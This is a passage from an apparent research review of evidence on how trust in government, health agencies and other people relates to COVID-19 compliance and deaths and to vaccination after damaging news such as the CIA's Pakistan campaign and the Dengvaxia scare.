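In these results, higher trust in government was never associated with more infections or deaths, but it often had no link with either. The two results hardest to reconcile with the Lancet study reused its infection estimates and found no link with trust in government. When Dolan analyzed trust in government, interpersonal trust, corruption, inequality and income together, interpersonal trust and low corruption were still associated with fewer infections, but trust in government was not. Dolan's trust scores appear to come from the same surveys that Bollyky and colleagues used, so different trust data probably don't explain the disagreement.

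In Dolan's analysis, trust in government was linked only to deaths, and only after controlling for health care quality, population age, the accuracy of death reporting and the control of other infectious diseases. With these controls, adding both kinds of trust raised the share of variation explained from 40% to 51%. Because the link depends on these controls, it is weaker evidence than one that appears with or without them. Dolan also found a larger role for state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and suggested that trust helps partly by making governments more capable. If that is right, some of the benefit of trust builds up over many years, and a sudden fall in trust would not remove it all at once.

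Da Silva and colleagues used a procedure that discards variables that add little to the model, so it can drop trust merely because trust is correlated with a variable already included. Their null results therefore don't prove that trust was irrelevant. Their positive result is more informative, because the measure of trust in politicians dates from 2017 and 2018, before the pandemic could affect it. The link appeared by the end of 2021 but not by the end of 2020, as one would expect if trust worked mainly through vaccination. Trust in politicians also had a correlation of 0.41 with the number of vaccine doses a country gave. But the link had disappeared by the end of 2022, and the Lancet study found its link before vaccination began, so the timing only partly fits this explanation.

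Wang studied 2020 to 2022 and included only OECD members, which are mostly rich, removing many of the differences between rich and poor countries. Each additional percentage point of people who trusted their government was associated with about 13 fewer deaths per million, a little under 1% of the average. Wang did not control for vaccination, and the trust figures come from the same years as the deaths.

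### Counting deaths differently

The finding that preparedness was useless has not held up well. Better-prepared countries test more and record deaths more completely, which makes them look worse, and they tend to have older populations, which die of COVID-19 at higher rates. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both problems. They took IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries up to the end of 2021 and divided each by the number of deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Before this adjustment, better-prepared countries had slightly more deaths. Afterwards they had fewer, with a correlation of −0.39. After controlling for income, each additional five points on the 100-point Global Health Security Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79. The United States had the highest score on the index but did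 worse than 40 of the 57 high-income countries.

Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that, among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic but lower ones by July 2021. PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, reports in a briefing that preparedness strongly predicted lower excess mortality outside islands but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. An island can close its borders, so its laboratories and plans may matter less.

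But Ledesma and colleagues' result depends on which death estimates are used. When they replaced IHME's figures with those from WHO or *The Economist*, the link with preparedness disappeared. Many countries don't record deaths well enough for anyone to know the total, and the three groups fill the gaps with different models. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Better-prepared countries again had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link weakened and was no longer significant in most years. Preparedness scores mostly reflected the difference between rich and poorer countries, and wealth itself was associated with fewer deaths. *Covid-19 related excess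 mortality* (Madden, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.69 between income per head and age-adjusted excess deaths in a selection of countries.

The link between trust and COVID-19 outcomes could also reflect wealth or how well a country is run. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted infections for income, and Wang's link held among mostly rich countries, so wealth probably isn't the whole explanation. How well a country is run is harder to rule out. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, countries with more public confidence in government had fewer deaths even after controlling for income, but deaths correlated much more strongly with government effectiveness (−0.60 against −0.37). Trust in the government's medical and health advice had no link with deaths after controlling for income. One would expect that measure to matter most if trust saved lives mainly through compliance, because it is the closest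 to whether people would follow guidance. Perhaps people in well-run countries have confidence in their government because it is good at its job, and it would have handled the pandemic fairly well even if they had trusted it less.

### When the epidemic changes the trust

The World Values Survey data in the Lancet study were collected from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic began, when it may already have lowered their trust.

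Evidence from the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed between 50 and 100 million people, suggests that such an effect is possible. No one surveyed trust at the time, so Aassve, Alfani and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemics and trust*, used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s whether most people can be trusted. People inherit some of their trust from their parents, so the trust of Americans with Italian ancestors should partly reflect attitudes in Italy when those ancestors left, whether before or after the pandemic. The survey doesn't record when an ancestor arrived, so the researchers inferred it from the respondent's birth year and the number of generations since migration, allowing 25 years for each.

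Across 18 countries of origin, each additional influenza death per 1,000 people was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in inherited interpersonal trust. Aassve and colleagues found no difference in trends between harder-hit and less affected countries in the two decades before 1911, which supports a causal interpretation. That interpretation is still uncertain because the study covers few countries, some with as few as 25 respondents in a period, and emigrants may not have been typical of those who stayed.

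Trust fell more, by 2.2 points, in countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War. The researchers attribute this to wartime censors, who hid how bad the epidemic was in the fighting countries, while people in neutral countries could read about it. If so, accurate news lowered trust. Aassve and colleagues suggest that open and reliable information might limit the damage in a modern pandemic, which is possible, but their own result suggests the opposite.

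If each death per 1,000 people lowered interpersonal trust by 1.4 points, a country such as Bulgaria or Bolivia, which lost more than four people per 1,000 to COVID-19, would have lost about six points. Trust differs between countries by tens of points, so this effect could explain only a small part of the Lancet correlation. It probably explains even less, because some of the surveys were done before the pandemic. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* reports a survey during COVID-19 in which agreement that most people can be trusted was 0.13 points lower than expected on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference small enough to be chance.

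Trust in government is more changeable, so reverse causation could matter more there, and it could bias the results in either direction. Aassve and colleagues cite research in which effective action against Ebola raised people's trust in the authorities. A capable government would then have both fewer infections and more trust, even if trust did nothing to prevent infections. But the review by Devine and colleagues found that governments in many countries gained trust after their first outbreaks, which would hide some of a real protective effect. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

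### Enforcement in place of trust

China had the fewest infections per person of any country in the Lancet study, and it relied heavily on compulsion. The government sealed off cities, tested whole populations and moved infected people into state quarantine. Vietnam, which also did well at preventing infections, closed its borders and put contacts of known cases in state facilities. In the Ebola epidemics, health workers depended on sick people to come forward and name their contacts. Mass testing finds many infected people whether or not they come forward. A state with enough laboratories and police therefore needs less voluntary cooperation, and a fall in trust should weaken its response less.

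China and Vietnam don't show that enforcement works without trust, because people in both countries report very high confidence in their government in international surveys. Some may be wary of giving any other answer. The two countries would still count as places with high trust and few infections, and would strengthen the Lancet correlation between trust and low infections even if quarantine alone had kept infections low. Compulsion on that scale wasn't necessary either, since Taiwan, a democracy, also kept infections low.

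Wang tested more directly whether trust matters less for strict rules, using data from rich countries and separating strict measures (stay-at-home orders, workplace closures and bans on gatherings) from milder ones (mask rules and public information campaigns). Countries that relied more on the milder measures had more deaths, probably because governments adopted them when outbreaks were already bad, but this pattern was weaker where more people trusted the government. Trust made no detectable difference for the strict measures. These results are what one would expect if advice depends on trust and enforced rules do not, but the evidence is weak because the strict measures themselves had no significant link with deaths in the regressions. Wang also cites a study by Zaki and colleagues that found no sign that trust made government measures more effective, and some sign of the reverse, possibly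 because people in high-trust countries are used to more freedom and resent losing it.

Compulsion also protects people only while it lasts. China lifted most of its controls in December 2022, when many older people had not had a booster dose, and the virus spread through most of the population within weeks. The government had been far more willing to order people to stay at home than to get vaccinated, so it still depended on persuasion for the measure that would have protected them best.

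## COVID-19 rules and behaviour within countries

Comparing places within one country removes many of the confounders that make the 177-country results hard to interpret. In March 2020, for example, Milan and Naples were under the same national lockdown, so the national government's competence, national wealth and the way Italy counts its dead can't explain any difference in how much people in the two cities went out. Regions still differ in income, age, crowding and how many jobs people can do from home, so researchers have to adjust for those. The comparison also misses any effect of trust on the government itself, such as how early it orders a lockdown, because every region gets the same order.

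### Phone data from Europe and the United States

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, compared 233 regions in 19 European countries. They used Google's mobility reports, which show how phone users' visits to shops, workplaces and other places changed from the weeks before 6 February 2020. They measured trust with a 2016 survey in which people rated their trust in politicians from 0 to 10. Each region's score was the share of people whose rating was above their country's average, so a Swedish region's score reflected trust relative to the Swedish average.

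People in trusting regions might always have gone out less, so visits during the lockdown alone would prove little. The researchers instead compared how much visits changed in each group (a "difference in differences"):

$$\text{effect} = (V_{\text{high, after}} - V_{\text{high, before}}) - (V_{\text{low, after}} - V_{\text{low, before}})$$

Here $V$ is the level of visits in high-trust or low-trust regions, before or after mid-March. With invented numbers, if visits fell by 62 points in high-trust regions and 60 in low-trust ones, the effect is −2. The method assumes that visits in the two groups would have kept following the same trend without the lockdowns. This is reasonable because the trends were almost identical in late February and early March.

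After mid-March, visits fell slightly further in the more trusting regions. Where trust was one standard deviation higher, meaning that ten more people in every hundred had above-average trust, visits to shops and places of recreation fell by an extra 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. Bargain and Aminjonov express this as 1.8% to 2.6% less mobility. Visits also fell by about half a percentage point for each additional point on a 100-point index of how strict the rules were, so that much extra trust went with about the same fall as one or two extra points of strictness.

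Trips to work and by public transport followed the same pattern. Visits to grocery stores and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed, did not differ between the groups, as one would expect if the gap in other trips reflects obedience to the rules. Two other survey questions, on satisfaction with the government and trust in it, gave similar results. The main weakness is that the researchers adjusted for unemployment, population density and national deaths but not for education or remote work. People in regions with many office workers may both trust politicians more and find it easier to stay at home.

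The gap also widened as the rules became stricter. In Wang's comparison of rich countries, by contrast, trust made no detectable difference for strict measures. The regional result seems more believable because it compares people facing the same rules, and because European lockdowns still depended heavily on individual choices that police couldn't always check, such as whether an outing was necessary.

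Small differences in contact can matter when infections are multiplying. Bargain and Aminjonov estimate that one standard deviation more trust would have meant 4,435 fewer deaths in Europe by 15 April 2020, about 5% of the roughly 90,000 recorded. They call the calculation purely indicative because it multiplies the trust gap by a separate, uncertain estimate of how mobility affects deaths.

Brodeur, Grigoryeva and Kattan made a similar comparison between US counties in *Stay-at-Home Orders, Social Distancing, and Trust*, also with phone data. Stay-at-home orders reduced movement by about 8 to 10 percentage points, and by more in high-trust counties. The difference was larger for trust in the press than for trust in science, medicine or government. Counties with more Democrats also reduced their movement more. Trust in the press follows party lines closely in America, so party differences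 may explain part of the gap between high-trust and low-trust counties.

### Health agencies and politicians

The European survey asked about trust in politicians, but people who trust politicians probably also trust doctors and civil servants, and trust in any of these groups could explain why they stayed at home. Badman, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these kinds of trust in *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*. Between October and December 2020, they surveyed 3,369 people in twelve countries and territories, including the United States, Germany, Japan and China. Respondents rated how much they trusted pandemic information from their national leaders and how competent they thought those leaders were, then did the same for national public health institutions. Respondents also estimated how often they wore a mask and kept their distance in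 situations where experts would advise it.

People with more trust in public health institutions wore masks and kept their distance more often, as did people with more trust in local hospitals and officials, in science, or in their friends and family. Trust in national leaders predicted neither behaviour once the other kinds of trust were accounted for, and its coefficient was slightly negative. The association with trust in health institutions held in most of the twelve places, while the association with trust in leaders varied between them.

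The size of the link with trust is clearest for people's belief that the measures worked. Badman and colleagues measured this belief by asking people how likely they were to catch COVID-19 if they followed all the guidelines and if they changed nothing, then taking the difference. One standard deviation more trust in health institutions, about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, was associated with an increase of 4.8 percentage points in that difference.

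Trust in leaders may still matter. The regression compares people who trust health institutions equally but differ in how much they trust leaders. The two kinds of trust tend to rise and fall together, so a scandal about a president could still reduce mask-wearing by lowering trust in the health agency as well. In most places, the respondents were also younger, better educated and less conservative than the population, and they reported their own behaviour. Still, one of the American studies reviewed by Devine and colleagues found a similar pattern, with compliance depending more on trust in whoever gave the orders than on trust in general.

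Badman and colleagues also asked whether governments had explained their reasons, sought feedback and admitted uncertainty. This openness was associated with more compliance only where it was also associated with more trust. Otherwise, it was associated with slightly less compliance or no difference. All the answers come from a single survey, so the order of events is uncertain, but the result fits the Monrovia finding that distrustful people did not lack information.

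Trust in news media had no clear link with wearing masks or distancing, unlike trust in the press in the American phone data. People who trusted social media more thought the measures were less effective. This is one of the few findings here that bear directly on information degradation, but it is weak evidence because people who already doubted the measures may have gone to social media to find agreement.

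### Trust between neighbours

Interpersonal trust had the stronger link with infections across countries, but its link with deaths within the United States is small. In *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Marziali, Hogg and colleagues (2024) took the answers of 10,963 people who were asked between 2002 and 2018 whether most people can be trusted, and averaged them within each of 374 counties. After adjusting for income, age, race, insurance, inequality, density and voting, they found that counties with more trust had fewer COVID-19 deaths up to October 2021.

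They estimate that a county where everyone trusts others would have 0.25 fewer deaths per 1,000 people than one where nobody does. The national death rate by then was a little over 2 per 1,000. Real counties differ much less in trust, and one standard deviation was associated with about 0.07 fewer deaths per 1,000. In the same regression, a county with ten percentage points more Republican voters had 0.33 more deaths per 1,000, which is larger than the effect of the entire range of trust. Even the small trust estimate is shaky. Each county had on average 29 respondents over 16 years, and the analysis appears to count every respondent as a separate observation although everyone in a county shares one death rate, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

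Other American evidence points in the opposite direction. Marziali and colleagues cite research that found social capital (the strength of local ties and shared norms) protective in liberal counties and a risk in conservative ones. This is consistent with the review by Devine and colleagues, which describes counties where trusting people copied neighbours who opposed the rules. The same copying would spread mask-wearing where most neighbours wear masks.

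Interpersonal trust can also bring people into closer contact, and its effect on compliance varies. Some studies reviewed by Marziali and colleagues found more deaths where interpersonal trust was higher, apparently because people there socialised more. Badman and colleagues found that people who trusted strangers less complied more, perhaps because they saw strangers as a source of infection.

### Three years in the German states

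Most of the mobility evidence covers a few weeks in 2020. Kuhbandner and Reitzner (2025), in *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed Germany's 16 states for three years, and their results seem at first to count against trust. They measured trust as the average share of people with high trust in governments, parliaments, parties, courts, police and public media, using a telephone survey of about 5,000 people shortly before the pandemic. They calculated excess mortality from life tables.

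In the first year, from April 2020 to March 2021, states with more trust in their institutions had lower excess mortality (correlation −0.64). But excess mortality then rose more in states with higher trust, both from the first year to the second (0.55) and from the second to the third (0.59).

The reversal is partly arithmetic, because a state that does well at first has more room to get worse. Schleswig-Holstein had 2.8% fewer deaths than expected in the first year and 8.8% more in the third, while Saxony went from 14.6% more to 6.0% more. Over all three years, excess mortality was 1.7% in Schleswig-Holstein and 9.0% in Saxony. Combining the yearly correlations, weighted by how much the states differed in each year, gives a correlation of roughly −0.5 between trust and excess mortality for the whole period. This is borderline evidence, because there are only 16 states and Saxony's high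 mortality in the first winter accounts for much of the correlation. But it suggests that the more trusting states kept part of their early advantage.

Delayed infection would produce this pattern. States with few reported infections in the first year had more in the third, and so did states with more trust. Kuhbandner and Reitzner emphasise another possibility, that vaccination had harmful effects, and call for urgent investigation of it. More trusting states had higher vaccination rates, and the link between trust and the third-year rise disappeared once the researchers accounted for vaccination.

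Kuhbandner and Reitzner's data can't support the vaccine explanation over the alternatives. States with high vaccination rates were largely the ones that had escaped the early waves (the correlation between vaccination and excess mortality over the first two years was −0.90), so a regression on 16 data points can barely separate the two effects. Kuhbandner and Reitzner cite studies of individuals that put vaccine protection against death at 91% soon after vaccination and 86% later. A study of deaths in Frankfurt attributed the excess there in 2022 to a severe influenza wave and, according to Science Feedback's *German study showed COVID-19, flu caused deaths in Frankfurt during pandemic*, could not confirm the vaccine explanation. Kuhbandner and Reitzner reply that states with more reported influenza did not have higher excess mortality. They also say that their correlations do not establish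 a cause.

### When trust lowers people's guard

Trust can also make people less careful, because someone who believes the authorities have an epidemic under control sees less need to act. *The paradox of trust* (Wong and Jensen, 2020) describes this in Singapore between January and April 2020. The government was widely trusted and deliberately stressed how bad things might become, which the researchers call "defensive pessimism". Yet social media posts and online focus groups showed that many people thought the risk was low and did not follow the advice.

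The evidence is preliminary. Focus groups can show that a way of thinking exists but not how common it is, and IPUR, the Singapore risk institute where Jensen works, limits the finding to "some groups". Singapore also had few cases for most of those months, so people who thought their risk was low may have been right. But the link between trust in government and a lower sense of danger also appeared in a ten-country study.

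*Risk-driven or authority-based*, a study of China, found that fear of the virus was less strongly linked to compliance among people who trusted the government and experts. The study's explanation is that trust made people complacent, but the same result would appear if trusting people followed the rules whether or not they were afraid.

The Singapore and European findings are compatible if trust reassures people before a clear order and helps persuade them to obey after one. The European phone data offer weak evidence for this. In one of Bargain and Aminjonov's two estimates, high-trust regions reduced their movement less than low-trust regions while the rules were lax. The difference disappeared when they gave each country equal weight, and they concluded that the relationship between trust and movement had not reversed.

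### The surge of trust in spring 2020

Trust often rises sharply when a crisis begins, whereas the evidence above treats it as something people already have. Falcone, Colì and colleagues (2020), in *All We Need Is Trust*, surveyed 4,260 Italians between 9 and 14 March 2020, as the lockdown spread from the north to the whole country. Three-quarters had high or extreme trust in the authorities' handling of the emergency, although surveys had long found low trust in institutions in Italy. The figure probably overstates the change, because participants recruited one another, 72% had a degree, and the question was about the epidemic rather than the government in general.

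Other countries had a similar rise in trust. Political scientists have several explanations, including that people may rally behind whoever is in charge when they face a common threat, or that they may be rewarding a government for acting. Devine and colleagues describe a Dutch survey that questioned the same people repeatedly and found that trust rose with the number of infections, while the lockdown had no additional effect. Another study found that Italy's lockdown increased support for governments in countries that had not yet locked down. Both results favour the first explanation, because people were crediting their leaders for events those leaders had not controlled.

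The surge matters for compliance because, in the first weeks, people may cooperate even with a government they normally distrust. Falcone and colleagues cite a survey of 3,452 Italian adults, conducted from 18 to 20 March 2020. Even respondents who distrusted the government, or thought it had lied about the crisis, believed its advice and claimed to be following it. Fear of the disease was probably enough to make them cooperate.

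It is less clear how quickly the extra trust disappeared, since the studies Devine and colleagues reviewed had all appeared by July 2020. In the United States, the surge in trust after 11 September 2001 disappeared within a few years. Compliance with COVID-19 rules fell faster than that. *Motivations and Limits for COVID-19 Policy Compliance in Germany and Switzerland* cites surveys in which compliance was already falling in Norway and Germany during spring 2020. *A global analysis of the effectiveness of policy responses to COVID-19* measures compliance as the correlation between how strict a country's rules were and how long people stayed at home. The average was above 65% in the first half of 2020 and dropped markedly by the end of the year. Fatigue and falling death rates could explain this drop without any loss of trust. Either way, a country's ordinary level of trust probably matters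 least in the first weeks and more once people tire of the rules.

### Trust in whom, and for what

The best evidence that trust matters for compliance is for trust in the health agencies, hospitals and local officials that give the advice. This trust seems to affect behaviour that is hard to check, such as wearing a mask or keeping a distance. Higher trust in politicians was associated with slightly fewer outings during lockdowns, probably in part because people who trust politicians also tend to trust those other bodies. Trust in other people reinforces whatever behaviour is already common in a neighbourhood. Confidence that the government has everything under control can lead people to take fewer precautions until it tells them clearly what to do.

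If AI makes people more cynical about politicians but doesn't change their opinion of the health agency, compliance should therefore fall only slightly. It would fall more if the cynicism extended to the agency.

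## Vaccination after damaging information

The COVID-19 studies mostly compared people or places that already differed in trust. Trust can also fall suddenly, when news makes a health authority look dishonest or careless. Childhood vaccination is a good way to study the effect of such a fall, because health workers record doses on a card and parents decide again with each new baby. Researchers can compare children born shortly before the news with children born shortly after.

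### The CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with his sister's, who had died in Boston. As cover, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign. Afridi hired health workers who did not know the real purpose. The vaccines were genuine as far as anyone knows, and it is still unclear whether the team got any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July *The Guardian* revealed the CIA's role in the campaign.

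The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and they could now point to a vaccinator who had worked for the CIA. In a religious ruling in June 2012, they warned that "polio agents could also be spies".

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimated how the news affected vaccination, using a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. The researchers counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the dose recorded on the child's vaccination card. Parents who had a baby vaccinated against polio usually did so in the first three months, so the researchers treated children born from July 2011 as fully exposed to the news and those born before March 2011 as unexposed.

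To measure how likely parents were to hear and believe the Taliban's message, they used each district's 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The method is again a difference in differences, this time between older and younger children in districts with more and less Islamist support.

| First dose of vaccine | Average share of children vaccinated | Extra fall where Islamist support was one standard deviation higher |
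| --- | --- | --- |
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points |
| All three | 24.9% | 5.7 points |

Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% more in a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support than in one at the 10th. This gap of ten or eleven percentage points is about as large as the gap in compliance between the most and least trusting people in Monrovia. However, the vaccination figures are based on doses recorded on cards, whereas people in Monrovia described their own behaviour. Vaccination had followed similar trends in both kinds of district before the news, so a coincidence is unlikely.

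The estimate leaves out any fall in vaccination that all districts shared. That fall was probably small, because vaccination changed little after July 2011 in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support. Parents there had the same access to news of the CIA's campaign, which Pakistan's mainstream media covered widely while generally supporting vaccines. Vaccination fell more where many people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings, although the survey of news habits dates from 2013 and the scandal may have changed those habits. Girls' vaccination against polio and diphtheria also fell about three points more than boys', which fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise girls.

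The true story seems to have done much of its damage by making older, false stories believable. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann attribute the fall in vaccination to the true and false stories together.

Officials held about as many vaccination drives in strongly Islamist districts as elsewhere, so parents' refusals probably explain the fall in vaccination better than a shortage of vaccine. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant. Nobody measured their trust in health workers directly, but it is hard to explain why they would turn away from doctors and vaccines at the same time unless they had lost some of that trust.

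Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year for each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, which nearly doubles the average. This figure is less certain because it rests on four years of data, including 2014, when militants had already been attacking vaccinators for two years.

The damage shrank fairly quickly, and vaccination rates among children born after mid-2012 were closer to their earlier level. Around then, vaccinators began working with religious leaders and carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines, which may have helped, much as neighbours helped in Liberia. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

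Parents who suspected vaccinators of spying were right about one campaign and had good reason not to trust the people who ran it. But they were wrong about the vaccine, and that mistake put their children at risk.

### The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippine Department of Health began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease. In November 2017 its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. The government suspended the programme, but more than 830,000 children had already received at least one dose.

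*Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of children in the programme had already had dengue, so the vaccine probably gave them some protection. It may have put the rest, very roughly 125,000 to 165,000 children, at greater risk. Parents generally couldn't tell which group their child was in, so their fear was reasonable even though most children were not in danger.

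*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compares people's answers in 2015 and 2018 to the same questions about vaccines in general.

| Share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

These falls are among the largest in this subject, and they extend well beyond the product at fault. Larson told VOA that the government's response was highly political, that the affair was used to attack the previous administration, and that the uproar "bled into" confidence in other vaccines. Filipino parents' trust in the government also fell, according to *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of caregivers near Manila. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, an analysis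 of Philippine television coverage of vaccines, reports that overall vaccination rates then fell sharply and that this helped cause outbreaks of measles and polio.

The Philippine case is weaker evidence of causation than Pakistan's. It has no comparison group, and *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence also fell sharply in Indonesia between 2015 and 2018. The table counts only people who agreed strongly, so someone who moved to milder agreement looks the same as someone who turned against vaccines. The Philippine health service was short of staff and had to reach people across thousands of islands, so some children would have missed their measles vaccine anyway.

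Other countries received the same announcement from Sanofi, and some only changed their guidance. The news was far worse for the Philippines, which had already given the vaccine to hundreds of thousands of children, but much of what followed there came from how people presented the news. Dengvaxia doesn't protect everyone it is meant to protect, so doctors expected some vaccinated children to get dengue. When they did, the public and the media widely blamed the vaccine. A speaker at a later dengue conference complained that nobody had properly evaluated many of the children's deaths. As in Pakistan, a true and serious disclosure made unproven claims easier to believe.

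Confidence had risen again by 2019 but was still below its 2015 level. The same speaker said in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* that fear of Dengvaxia later reduced uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and several neighbouring countries. That is one doctor's judgement, not a measured effect, but if it is right, a scandal over one disease weakened the response to another three years later.

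### Admitting a drawback

Officials may be tempted to keep quiet about bad news about a vaccine if it does this much harm. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read open messages about either its good or its bad features.

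Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Officials who admit a drawback therefore lose some vaccinations now but may be better placed in the next emergency. The experiments did not test this, as they measured trust only soon after people read a message. Petersen told Aarhus University that people who hesitate because of an honest warning have a reason for it, so the authorities can still discuss it with them.

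The timing of the bad news also matters. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults an announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. One group saw a government representative speak with certainty, and the other saw one who admitted uncertainty. Everyone then received information that conflicted with the announcement. Willingness to be vaccinated fell further in the first group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and so did trust in the government. Philippine parents were in a similar position to the first group, except that they learned of the risk after their children had been injected.

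Admitting uncertainty helps only when the uncertainty is real, as an American case shows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had correctly said that there is no link. The page now says that studies have not ruled out a link and that health authorities have ignored evidence for one.

Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, randomly assigned 2,989 American adults to read the old text, the new text or neither. According to *Words matter*, a report from CIDRAP, the infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to get them and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics. The new text accuses health authorities of hiding something, which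 may explain the loss of trust better than its tone does. Readers who trusted the CDC less after seeing a misleading page were, in a sense, right to do so, but they also became less willing to take vaccines that work.

Evidence from the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic suggests that trust does not automatically lead to vaccination. *Italian Community Psychology in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Di Napoli, Guidi and colleagues, 2021) summarises several studies in which public trust helped persuade people to follow health advice during that pandemic. One of them, by van der Weerd and colleagues, found that trust did not always lead people to protect themselves. Another, by Rönnerstrand, linked vaccination to interpersonal trust, specifically to living among people who trust one another. This roughly matches the comparison of 177 countries, where both kinds of trust were associated with higher COVID-19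 vaccination in richer countries. Openness that raises trust in a health agency should therefore raise later vaccination somewhat, but probably by less than it raises trust.

### Falsehoods and half-truths on Facebook

In Pakistan and the Philippines, true news and false claims spread together, so neither case shows the effect of fabrications alone. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, separated the two for COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. They reasoned that a post can change behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it changes their minds.

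The researchers first ran randomised experiments with a total of 18,725 participants, showing people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and asking whether they intended to be vaccinated. False claims, such as that the vaccine contained microchips, lowered that intention by 1.5 percentage points. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine could harm a person's health, whether the headline was true or false.

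Next they had other people rate the headlines and used software to extend the results to 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook between January and March 2021, when the American vaccination campaign was starting. Facebook's own data supplied the number of views. The total effect per user is then

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j v_j \, e_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the number of views of link $j$, $e_j$ is the change in intention that one view causes, and $N$ is the number of users, about 233 million.

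Fact-checkers had flagged some of these links as false. The flagged links had 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of all the links, which is about 0.04 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, that gives a loss of roughly 0.06 points per user, close to the 0.05 that CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives for the full calculation. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine were less persuasive per view, but people saw them hundreds of millions of times. The researchers estimated the effect of these stories at 2.28 points per user, 46 times that of the flagged links.

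The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on Facebook see only the headline. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the story had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links together. If each view was about a sixth as persuasive as a view of a flagged falsehood, this headline would have done as much damage as all the flagged links combined.

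A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users means about 5.3 million fewer people intending to be vaccinated. Not everyone who intends to be vaccinated follows through, and the researchers roughly estimate that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content. Both figures extrapolate a long way from survey results. People in a survey have to look at a headline, whereas Facebook users scroll past most of them, and an effect measured minutes after reading may fade before someone books an appointment. The ratio between the two kinds of content is more reliable than either total, because most of these errors affect both kinds similarly.

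The ratio is only a rough comparison of false and true links, because fact-checkers can't check everything and some unflagged links were probably false. But sources that raters considered unreliable had only 5.1% of the views, so most of the unflagged material must have come from other sources. Allen said in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) that fake news is a tiny part of what people see day to day, and that most people see either mainstream news or no news at all.

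A more serious objection is that Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people, so moderation may partly explain the low reach of fabrications. Fabrications would presumably spread further on a platform without moderation. The study also covered only links, not the videos, pictures and private messages through which people pass on many rumours.

Even with those reservations, the evidence from all three countries is consistent. True news of real wrongdoing or a real risk, and accurate stories with misleading headlines, did more measured harm than fabrications did alone. The number of fakes is therefore a poor measure of the harm. If AI makes false posts a hundred times more common but people spend the same time reading them, $v$ in the formula stays the same, and so does the harm.

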